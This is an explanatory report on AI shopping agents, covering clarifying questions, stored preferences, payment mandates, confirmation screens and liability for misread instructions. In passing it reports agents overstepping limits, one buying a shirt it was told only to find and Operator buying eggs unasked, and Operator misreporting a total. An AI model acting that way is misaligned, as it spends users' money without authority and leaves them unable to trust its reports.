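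The final set has 285 tasks from three sources, covering office work, programming and online tools. The table gives results for the 100 online-tool tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. A simulated user answered questions about the missing information.

| Model | Complete task | Piece missing, can't ask | Piece missing, can ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
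| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered roughly half or more of what the agents had lost. But the size of the loss depends on which tasks were selected, because Pu and colleagues deliberately made half of them impossible without the missing information. All five models now have successors.

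Neither asking often nor asking rarely was best everywhere. GPT-5.2 asked questions in almost every attempt and gained one point more than Claude Opus 4.5, which asked less often. In the programming tasks, GPT-5.2's questions raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and stayed at 79%.

Agents sometimes did worse when an instruction described a detail vaguely than when it left the detail out. When they read "the file" or "an appropriate color", they often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail could prompt them to ask. "A cheap hotel" may mislead a booking agent in the same way, since the request seems to include a budget.

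### When questions become a burden

"Order the cheapest eggs for Sunday" leaves at least six details open. At $1 per question, asking about all six would cost the principal $6, nearly twice the price of a $3.40 dozen. An agent that looks up his usual type and shop, and the fees, might need to ask only how many eggs he wants.

Too many questions can also hurt the result. As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions in their tests, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suspect that long exchanges distract the agent from the task.

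Agents ask fewer questions when they know that a user's time is valuable. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. With fewer than half as many questions, it kept about two-thirds of the improvement in partial progress on the tasks, so it seems to have dropped the less useful questions first.

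These experiments still understate the burden, because simulated users are easier to question than real ones. The simulated shopper in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives one fact per question, volunteers nothing, and says it has no preference when a question doesn't apply. A real person might give the agent several facts at once, or close the app instead of answering.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) studied real people and found a less obvious drawback of asking questions. Participants who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing the model's response, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who hadn't. They were faster whether the response was right or wrong. Perhaps answering the questions had helped them think the task through, so they needed less time. But they may also have trusted the response more because the model had consulted them. If so, a principal who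 has just answered three questions about a hotel could skim the final summary and miss a wrong date.

An agent can take up less of the user's attention by choosing when to ask. Some shopping agents ask before they have searched, so their questions may be ones the shop's page would have answered. Others ask only halfway through, when they may already have done a lot of wasted searching. For a purchase, the best time to ask is usually after a quick lookup and before the agent spends any money.

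### When to state an assumption instead

Suppose an agent booking a hotel can add parking for $40, which the principal can cancel until the day before. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance he isn't driving. Silently assuming that he is driving would cost him $8 on average (20% of $40), so a $1 question is clearly better than guessing.

A stated assumption may be better still. The agent adds the parking and writes, "I assumed you're driving. You can cancel the parking until Thursday." Say the message takes 10 cents' worth of attention to read, and cancelling takes $2 of trouble. If *r* is the chance that he reads the message in time, the average cost is

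$0.10 + 0.2 × [*r* × $2 + (1 − *r*) × $40]

If there is a 95% chance that he will read the message, this comes to $0.88, slightly less than the cost of asking. At 50% it comes to $4.30, and the agent should ask. The advantage depends on whether he can undo the action and will read the message while he still can. If the parking were non-refundable, he would only learn from the message that he had lost $40.

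An agent that proposes a choice before paying avoids most of this risk, because there is nothing to cancel. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a shopping benchmark, tells its agents that showing a product can reveal as much as asking a question, since a shopper who dislikes the product will say what is wrong with it. A refused product uses up twice as much of the shopper's patience as a question. Under this rule, showing a product uses less patience on average than asking when the agent is more than 50% sure the shopper will accept it.

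The agent should state its assumption where the principal will see it, while he can still change the order. "I assumed 12 eggs" at the top of a short message gives him a real chance to correct it. If the same words appear at the bottom of a long receipt, or in a notification that arrives after the shop has packed the bag, he is little better off than if the agent had said nothing.

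## What do standing preferences, mandates and confirmation steps settle?

A principal who has told his agent that he buys free-range eggs shouldn't have to repeat it every week. The agent can store this as a standing preference, so it has less to guess. The principal can also sign a mandate, which blocks purchases outside its limits, or approve each order in a confirmation step, where he may catch a bad guess before paying.

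### What to store with a preference

"Buys lactose-free milk" is a poor record on its own because it omits how the agent knows this, whom the milk is for and whether that person still wants it. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that adds these details. The table applies the system's four fields to an invented case, a carton bought for a visitor.

| Field | Record | Mistake it helps prevent |
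|---|---|---|
| Claim | Buys lactose-free milk | Forgetting the preference |
| Evidence | One order, on 3 November | Treating a single purchase as a habit |
| Scope | While his sister is staying | Buying it for the rest of the household |
| Status | Superseded on 20 November by ordinary milk | Buying it after she has left |

When a request arrives, a small language model reads the user's history and passes only the relevant records to the agent. In one example, a user orders dinner. The agent receives records showing that he is on a bland diet and works late at a hospital, but not that his partner is vegetarian or that he once asked for oat milk. Lu and colleagues found that this method worked better than other memory systems on two benchmarks. It also worked better than giving the agent the full history on the benchmark that involved ordering and booking.

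### When an old preference becomes a wrong default

A stored preference can become outdated without the principal correcting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The agent should then stop suggesting bike routes, even though the user never said he had stopped cycling.

The best model got only 55.2% of the answers right. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5, and the leading models have since been replaced by newer ones. The tested models often found the new information but didn't act on it. A shopping agent with this weakness could read that a user has a new lease in Portland and still send the groceries to their old address in Seattle.

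Some of the clues are too weak to justify changing an order, though. In another example, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, which is supposed to show that the user has moved. But the user could also be on holiday in Arizona. An agent that changed the delivery address on this evidence would be replacing one assumption with another, so it should ask the user first.

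### Asking now for a later purchase

An agent can also ask about preferences before it needs them. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Each agent helped 20 simulated users with everyday tasks and could ask them questions. The users then went offline, and the agent had to make decisions that depended on preferences they hadn't volunteered, such as avoiding crowded events.

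The table shows how often the agents made the right decision.

| Model | No special instruction | Told it may ask about lasting preferences | Told to ask in every session | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
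| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3% | 19.4% | 25.3% | 93.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0% | 21.2% | 23.9% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

The agents could use a preference once they had it, but they rarely asked about the ones that mattered later. When told to ask in every session, seven of the eight did so, but only about 6% to 10% of their questions matched such a preference. The eighth, MiniMax M2.7, mostly ignored the instruction.

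The study's design partly explains the gap. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that an agent would usually violate if it didn't know about them. They also wrote the everyday tasks without reference to those preferences, so the agents had few clues about what to ask. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but they would face the same difficulty.

Shopping is easier in this respect, because people buy many of the same things again. Suppose answering a question about free-range eggs takes attention that the principal values at $1, and the answer saves him 10 cents per order on average. Asking isn't worthwhile for a single order, but it breaks even after 10. If there is a 5% chance before each new order that he has changed his mind, breaking even takes 14 orders, and the expected total saving can never exceed $2. This assumes that an outdated answer is useless but harmless. If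 it leads to wrong orders, the agent has to check from time to time that the answer still holds.

### Can an instruction be complete in advance?

Some preferences don't exist until the principal sees the options. Someone shopping for running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, then want them as soon as the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The agent couldn't have learned this by asking about his requirements at the start.

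*Evaluating User-Agent Collaboration Under Realistic User Preference Dynamics* (2026) calls these triggered preferences. It introduces AcCoRD, a benchmark with 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. (ACCORD, the method that looks up missing facts before an agent acts, is a separate project.) The table compares triggered preferences with ones the simulated user already had and would reveal if asked. A score of 1 means the agent satisfied all of them.

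| Model | Shopping, already held | Shopping, triggered | Travel, already held | Travel, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

All five models did worse on triggered preferences, and telling them to consider missing information about the user did not consistently improve their results. Newer models have since replaced all five.

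The very low shopping scores are less convincing than the travel scores. The shopping scenarios contain only about 35 triggered preferences, and some are odd. In one, a shopper wants protein powder in a tub of exactly 19 servings, but reveals this only if the agent mentions that size. The shop has 1.2 million products, so an agent could search sensibly and never mention 19 servings. An agent booking travel chooses from about 14 options per booking and is more likely to come across the detail that matters.

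AcCoRD also can't show how often real people form preferences this way, because that assumption is built into its scenarios. But the shoe example is realistic enough to raise doubt that an instruction for an unfamiliar purchase can be complete. To give a complete instruction for a first pair of running shoes, the principal would have to know the market before sending the agent to look at it. An instruction to buy the same dozen eggs as last week can be complete, or close to it.

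### How a mandate records a purchase

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The first version of AP2 had three main records. An Intent Mandate covered purchases made while the user was away. It could list product categories or specific products, an expiry time and a plain-language statement of how the agent understood the request. A Cart Mandate recorded the exact items, price and destination that the user had approved. The card network and the card's issuer received a Payment Mandate, which showed that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

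AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganises these into two, a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. Either can be open, which means that it sets limits for a future order, or closed, which means that it applies to one specific order. If the principal is present, he approves the closed mandates himself. If he is going to be away, the process works like this:

1. The agent turns his request into limits and repeats back what it thinks he wants.
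2. He approves the open mandates on a screen that a language model isn't allowed to control.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs the resulting order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order.
5. The shop checks the order against every limit on the goods, while the company that provides the payment details checks the limits on payment.

A shop that can't tell whether an order meets the limits can refuse it and bring the principal back to approve it himself.

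### Running shoes, size 9, under $100

Suppose the principal asks for "running shoes, size 9, under $100" and lets the agent buy them when a suitable pair is on sale. With the limits from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the mandates might look like this.

| Request | Limit in the mandates | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | A list of acceptable products, each with a number and a title | The shoes are for trails, and he runs on roads |
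| Size 9 | No separate field, so it depends on the product number | He wears a men's 9 and gets a women's 9 |
| One pair | Quantity: 1 | Little |
| Under $100 | A maximum payment of $99.99 | He can't return them |

The agent lists three shoes in a men's 9, and he approves them because he recognises the brand. A week later, the price of one drops to $89 and the agent buys it. The order passes every check, but the pair is made for trails, with deep grips, while he is training on pavement, and it arrives two days after his race. The mandates can limit the payment date, but the documentation defines no limit for the delivery date.

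The documentation's example has a similar weakness. The open mandate gives the title of an acceptable shoe as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and only the product number shows that it is a women's 9. If the approval screen displayed only titles, the principal could approve the wrong size with no way to notice. The title in the final order includes the size, but he isn't there to see it.

Developers can add limits, such as a delivery date or a type of running surface. But a shop has to reject any limit that it doesn't recognise, so a more precise mandate may lead to more refused orders. AP2 also leaves it to the agent to work out what the user wants before the mandate exists, so if the agent misunderstands, the shop will enforce a mandate that contains the mistake.

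A shop can also choose a literal reading. In an example from the first version of AP2, a user wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. The shop has three qualifying kinds of seat. It may ask the user to choose, or it may supply the cheapest, even though the user asked for the closest.

### Do mandates prevent unwanted purchases?

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider all have accurate records, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The shop saw only that the agent had permission to use the account, which the user may have granted weeks earlier. The article's headline says that tracking is "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't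 approve, which is a stronger claim than the article itself makes.

Luitel wants the instruction to be sent with the order so that the shop can check it before taking payment, and says that AP2 meets some of the requirements for this. The remaining criticism is that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records, or how anyone can retrieve them.

The headline seems to understate the protection AP2 gives at shops that use it. A shop that follows the protocol must have a valid mandate before it completes an order, so it would refuse to sell the shirt if the user had never signed one. The same check would have stopped Operator from buying Fowler's eggs. It offers no protection at a shop that accepts an ordinary login and a saved card, which is how Operator bought the eggs.

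The designers assume that somebody will manage to manipulate the agent, and argue that a mandate's limits would still keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". For the shoes, the bound is $99.99. A mandate that allowed the same payment every month for a year, with no overall budget, would raise it to $1,199.88. The bound also depends on careful programming. The documentation defines the maximum payment in cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, and a developer who confused dollars and cents could set a limit 100 times too high.

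That is a good argument about large losses, but it hardly applies to misread requests, which often stay well within the budget. The first version of AP2 lists the evidence for two kinds of "mispick", one where the user approved a cart with the wrong item and one where the agent broke limits the user had signed. The trail shoes fit neither kind, because he never saw the final cart and the agent kept to every limit.

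### What a confirmation step should show

A confirmation step would probably have saved him from the trail shoes if the summary had contained the right details. Current systems differ in whether they require one. ChatGPT Wallet has the user review a purchase before paying, while AP2 also lets users skip the final check by approving limits in advance.

The documentation includes a sample screen for a purchase of one "Adult Holland Lop Rabbit" at $150. It shows the shop, item, quantity, price and total, but not when the rabbit will arrive or whether the buyer can return it. A summary for the shoes would be more useful if it included the arrival date and whether the buyer can return them.

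| Detail | Example | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Item and variant | Trail running shoes, men's US 9 | Wrong kind or size |
| Quantity with its unit | 1 pair | Two pairs, or for eggs, four cartons instead of four eggs |
| Total price | $97.40, including delivery and tax | A late fee |
| Full date and zone | Arrives Monday 14 December 2026, by 9 p.m. New York time | Delivery after the race |
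| Substitutions | Black, because blue is sold out | An unwanted replacement |
| Assumptions | "I assumed you run on trails." | A wrong guess about the purpose |
| Way out | Free returns until 13 January 2027 | A purchase he can't undo |

The line about trails matters most here and is the hardest to produce. Ordinary software can copy the total and the delivery date from the shop's signed order, which rules out a false total like the $19.68 Operator reported. Only the agent can list its assumptions, and it will leave out any it doesn't identify as assumptions.

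### Reading the summary or approving by habit

A complete summary helps only if the principal reads it. Matt Smith checked out with 72 eggs in his cart, so a person can approve an obvious mistake, but we can't tell from one case how often this happens. The finding that people review a response faster after answering clarifying questions is only indirect evidence, since it doesn't come from purchases.

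Approving by habit can be reasonable. Suppose reading a summary takes 10 cents' worth of attention and one order in 100 contains a mistake that the reader would catch. If the mistake costs $3, as with a jar of jam, reading saves only 3 cents on average. For a $400 ticket, it saves $4. But someone who approves 50 jars of jam without reading may do the same with the ticket, because the screen looks identical.

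An agent could therefore ask for fewer confirmations and make the important ones look different. If the principal has already set a grocery limit, the agent might only send a receipt for a repeat order within it. It would still ask him to approve a first purchase, a non-refundable booking or a changed product, with the unusual detail at the top of the request: "These are trail shoes, and they arrive after Saturday's race."

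## Who bears the cost when an agent misreads an instruction?

If the shop won't take the trail shoes back, someone loses $89. People have sent others to buy things for them for centuries, so there is plenty of law about purchases that go wrong in this way. That law was made for human agents, but its main test, how a reasonable listener would understand the request, is close to the one in pragmatics.

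### What a human agent is allowed to do

In the United States, the usual starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law that judges often follow but don't have to. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces section 2.02, which defines actual authority. A human agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and also "acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In both cases, the agent may go only as far as he reasonably believes the principal wants when he decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, he must use that meaning. Otherwise he must read it as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context.

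In one of Open Casebook's illustrations, Paul hires Adam to arrange the purchase of first-edition gaming books. Adam can sign a purchase agreement because a reasonable person would take that to be part of the job. But the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has added a clause that requires any claim about the bullying to go to arbitration, and Adam has no authority to accept it. Reading Paul's instructions literally might stop Adam from agreeing to ordinary terms that Paul never mentioned, but letting Adam guess freely at what Paul wants would allow him to give up Paul's right to a trial.

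Courts have made similar distinctions. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, the court held that a tax and estate planning attorney lacked authority when he signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko*, in which roofers opened packages of shingles with terms printed on the outside, and the court held that those terms bound the homeowners. An agent that buys a non-refundable ticket looks more like the roofers, since nobody can buy the ticket without accepting its terms.

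In the egg example, this test leads to different results for the two kinds of misreading. A human shopper who paid $8.74 for six eggs would probably have exceeded his authority, because no reasonable person would read "cheapest" that way. If he bought a dozen without knowing about the brunch, he probably acted within his authority, and the principal has to pay for them despite needing 24. So when a request is ambiguous, the person who wrote it tends to bear the cost of a reasonable mistake.

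But a guess may not be reasonable if the agent could easily have asked. A shopper who realises that a request is unclear, and has a phone, should ask for instructions before he buys anything expensive, but he can't be expected to ask about a gap he had no reason to notice.

Two further rules affect who pays. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that a principal is responsible if something he said or did led the shop to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. If the principal told the shop that his assistant orders for him, the shop can hold him to the $8.74 purchase, and he has to recover the money from the assistant. Under the second rule, ratification, a principal can accept an unauthorised purchase afterwards. If he finds out what happened and cooks the eggs anyway, he will have trouble refusing to pay for them.

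### An AI agent can't pay for its mistakes

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't consent, own anything or be sued. A judge could still borrow the test in section 2.02 to decide whether the software misread a request, but would then have to choose whether the user, the company that made the agent, the seller or the payment provider should bear the loss.

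Who bears the cost is not settled. At a conference in June, Courtney Robinson of the financial technology company Akoya said that companies were negotiating liability with each other and had no common standard (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

Banks tend to want the user to pay. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares the agent to someone who borrows your credit card and buys the wrong thing, a purchase your bank would treat as authorised. But a New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

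The seller may end up paying for some errors, whatever the law says. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, told the June conference that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund.

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) suggests deciding in advance who bears the cost of a misread instruction, for example by assigning each kind of loss to whoever could prevent it most cheaply.

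### Target's terms and the right to return

Target updated its terms in March 2026 to cover purchases through Google's Gemini. If a customer lets the agent act for them, Target considers the agent's orders "transactions authorized by you", TechSpot reports. The terms make customers responsible for reviewing what the agent does, and Target doesn't promise that the agent will act as they intend.

A Target spokesperson said that customers can still return or exchange these products under the standard policy. For most groceries and clothes, that matters more than what the terms say about authorisation, since a customer who can return a shirt doesn't need to prove that the agent misread the instruction. The terms matter more when the customer can't return the product or doesn't notice the mistake in time.

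### What card disputes cover

US rules let cardholders challenge unauthorised charges and certain billing errors. But if the user authorised an agent to buy and it misunderstood him, he may be responsible for the charge, according to banks cited in KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Fowler could argue that Operator's egg purchase was unauthorised because he only asked it to find some. The owner of the trail shoes has a weaker case because he did want the agent to buy shoes. The grounds for a dispute also differ between credit and debit cards, as PYMNTS notes.

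ChatGPT Wallet keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). The shop still handles returns. The user's approval creates a record of what he authorised, which could help the shop as much as the user. If the screen showed the wrong date when he approved the booking with a face scan, he will find it hard to blame the agent.

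In April, Fortune (2026) reported that American Express had announced protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents. Under the terms in the company's *The next generation of commerce*, the protection covers the full charge and other reasonable costs if a purchase deviates from the request that the cardholder verified. The cardholder must first try to return the item where possible, and the agent must have sent American Express the verified request.

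American Express's cover for AI agent errors may not apply if the request is subjective, such as one for the "best" product. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error* gives the example of a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. A $270 room would clearly break the request, but people can disagree about what counts as "quiet". The cover therefore seems weakest for terms that are a matter of degree, where agents have to guess most.

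It also isn't clear that anyone can use this protection yet. Kiplinger described American Express in November as the only card provider offering it, but in the company's own terms, it promises the protection "in the future". When ChatGPT Wallet reached more American Express customers in December, the company said purchases would carry the card's usual benefits and protections (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*).

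Some companies prefer to block agents. JPMorgan Chase is stopping agents from shopping with credit card details that customers give them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports.

### UK law puts more pressure on the maker

The law firm CMS's analysis, *AI shopping agents*, argues that British consumer law already applies to companies that provide agents. If an agent gets the user's instructions wrong and this leads the average consumer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't, the provider may have committed a misleading commercial practice. Regulators could take action, and users might claim damages. A term excluding all the provider's liability would be unfair and unenforceable.

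CMS calls the legal position "uncertain and untested", and it is least certain for agents that buy without final approval. The rules assume that a person sees the main details and the total price just before placing the order. Someone who asks an agent for a blue XL T-shirt for £30 to £40 from any shop may see neither. CMS suggests that the shop could comply by giving this information to the agent, but no regulator has confirmed that.

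CMS expects that most buyers could return an unwanted item for a refund. That helps much less with travel, because the UK's general right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover flights.

### United's ban on booking agents

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines prohibited passengers from using AI agents to buy or change tickets. According to Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, United's definition covers an agent's actions "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves" them. An agent's booking therefore breaks the rule even if the passenger confirms it.

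United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three main reasons for the restriction. Sharing a login can expose personal data. Agents may also make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend miles. Having software complete some steps could also break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a person must confirm that the bags contain no banned items like explosives.

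The last reason is a good one for keeping agents away from check-in, but it doesn't explain why they can't book a seat. There may also be a commercial motive. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, reports that United's chief executive wants to avoid a new intermediary between the airline and its customers, and that United reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the rule. If so, a passenger could lose a booking even if the agent understood the instruction correctly.

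### The $3 jar and the $400 ticket

Suppose an agent buys the wrong $3 jar of jam from an American shop, and a $400 non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday.

| | $3 jar | $400 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The shop may refund it, but the trip isn't worth $3 | The fare rules out a refund, though many airlines allow free cancellation within a day of booking |
| Card dispute | Weak, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered | Weak, because the airline sold the seat that the agent ordered |
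| Seller's terms | Under terms like Target's, he authorised the order | With United, he may have broken the contract by using the agent |
| American Express cover, if available | Possible if his verified request named the flavour and he has tried to return the jar | Possible if the request gave the date, doubtful if it said "next Friday" |
| Who probably pays | The user, unless the shop refunds him | The user, unless he notices within a day or has special cover |

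The user probably pays for both the jar and the ticket. He has a remedy for the jar, but it isn't worth using. The ticket is worth disputing, but he may have no remedy unless he can recover the money from the agent's maker. Recovering it would probably require a record showing that his request was clear and the agent misread it.

If he approved the ticket in a confirmation step, his case is even weaker. American Express might treat the approved order as his verified request, so there would be no deviation to cover. Its protection would then be most useful for purchases he lets the agent make alone.

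### Do makers have enough reason to prevent these errors?

If users bear the cost of every error, makers have less reason to reduce silent assumptions. Suppose an agent buys a million jars of jam a year and gets 2% of them wrong, costing 20,000 users $3 each, or $60,000 in total. A $20,000 software change that halved the errors would save users $30,000, but the maker would pay for all of it and recover none of the savings directly.

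A maker could still lose customers if its agent keeps buying the wrong jam, but this incentive to prevent errors is weakest for silent assumptions, because users often don't notice them. The incentive could weaken further if makers start earning money from sellers, since an error that leads to a more expensive purchase might then earn the maker a larger fee. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that business models change.

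The main argument against making the agent's maker pay for every mistake is that users are best placed to state what they want. Only the user knows that ten people are coming to brunch, and he can type "24 eggs" in a second. If the maker paid for every mistake, he would have less reason to be specific. The agent might also ask too many questions, because its maker would pay for errors while users spent their time answering. A maker that ignored users' time would have the agent ask about a $3 jar even if the chance of error were only 1%.

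This reply works well for private facts but badly for literal readings. It is unreasonable to expect every user who asks for the cheapest eggs to add "but don't spend $7 on delivery" when the agent's maker can fix that error once for everyone. Under Wagman's lowest-cost test, the maker should therefore pay for the $8.74 box.

The case of the dozen eggs for brunch is harder because the user could easily have prevented the mistake, but only if he had known that the agent was guessing. One possible rule is that the maker pays for a wrong silent assumption, while the user pays if the agent stated the assumption clearly before the purchase and he didn't correct it. Makers would then have a reason to disclose guesses, though some might bury them in a list that nobody reads, so the rule would have to exclude disclosures made that way.

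Card companies have used liability to change other companies' behaviour before. When they introduced chips, they made whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. Wagman says this created a powerful incentive to upgrade. But deciding whether "the usual jam" was a clear request is much harder than checking whether a shop has a chip reader. That dispute may be worth having over a $400 ticket, but for a $3 jar it would be cheaper to refund the user.
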